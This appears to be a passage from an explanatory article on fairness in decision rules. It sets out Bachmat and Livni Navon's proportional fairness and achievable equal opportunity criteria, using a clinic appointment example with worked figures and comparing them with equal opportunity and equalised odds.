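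Bachmat and Livni Navon measure a group's benefit by the share of its members who are both ill and given an appointment, which is the group's base rate multiplied by its TPR. They prove that maximin on this measure gives the same result as equal opportunity if the base rates are equal, the clinic uses all its capacity and more appointments would help either group. With unequal base rates, the two can differ greatly. For the lender, equal benefits could mean 400 loans to repayers in each group, a TPR of 50% in group a and 80% in group b.

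They also show that the cost of equal opportunity, as a ratio, has no upper limit, and propose two alternatives with a limited cost. Proportional fairness chooses the rule that maximises

$\sum_g P(G=g)\,\log P(D=1, Y=1 \mid G=g)$

Because of the logarithm, finding one more ill patient counts for more in a group where the clinic finds few. The sum splits into a term that rewards finding more ill people overall and a penalty for moving away from the maximin result. In the example, proportional fairness gives each group 45 appointments, and the clinic finds 36 ill people in one group and 4.5 in the other. With two equal-sized groups and a calibrated score, the clinic always finds at least half as many ill people under proportional fairness as it could without a fairness constraint.

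Their other proposal, achievable equal opportunity, compares each group's result with what the clinic could achieve by giving that group every appointment. The clinic could then find 72 ill people in the well-documented group or nine in the other. Half of each is 36 and 4.5, so the result here is the same as under proportional fairness. With m groups, the clinic finds at least 1/m of the maximum under this proposal, provided it can choose its rule separately for each group.

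Both proposals still leave ill people in the well-documented group eight times as likely to be seen. Achievable equal opportunity allows this gap because the clinic knows so little about the other group, although poor records are not those patients' fault. The proposals also weaken the incentive to improve records that Hardt and colleagues wanted to create. With equally good records for both groups, the clinic could find 72 ill people under any of these rules. That is 56 more than it now finds under equal opportunity and 63 more than under equalised odds, but only 31.5 more than under either proposal. With no fairness constraint, the clinic already finds 72, so better records would add none.
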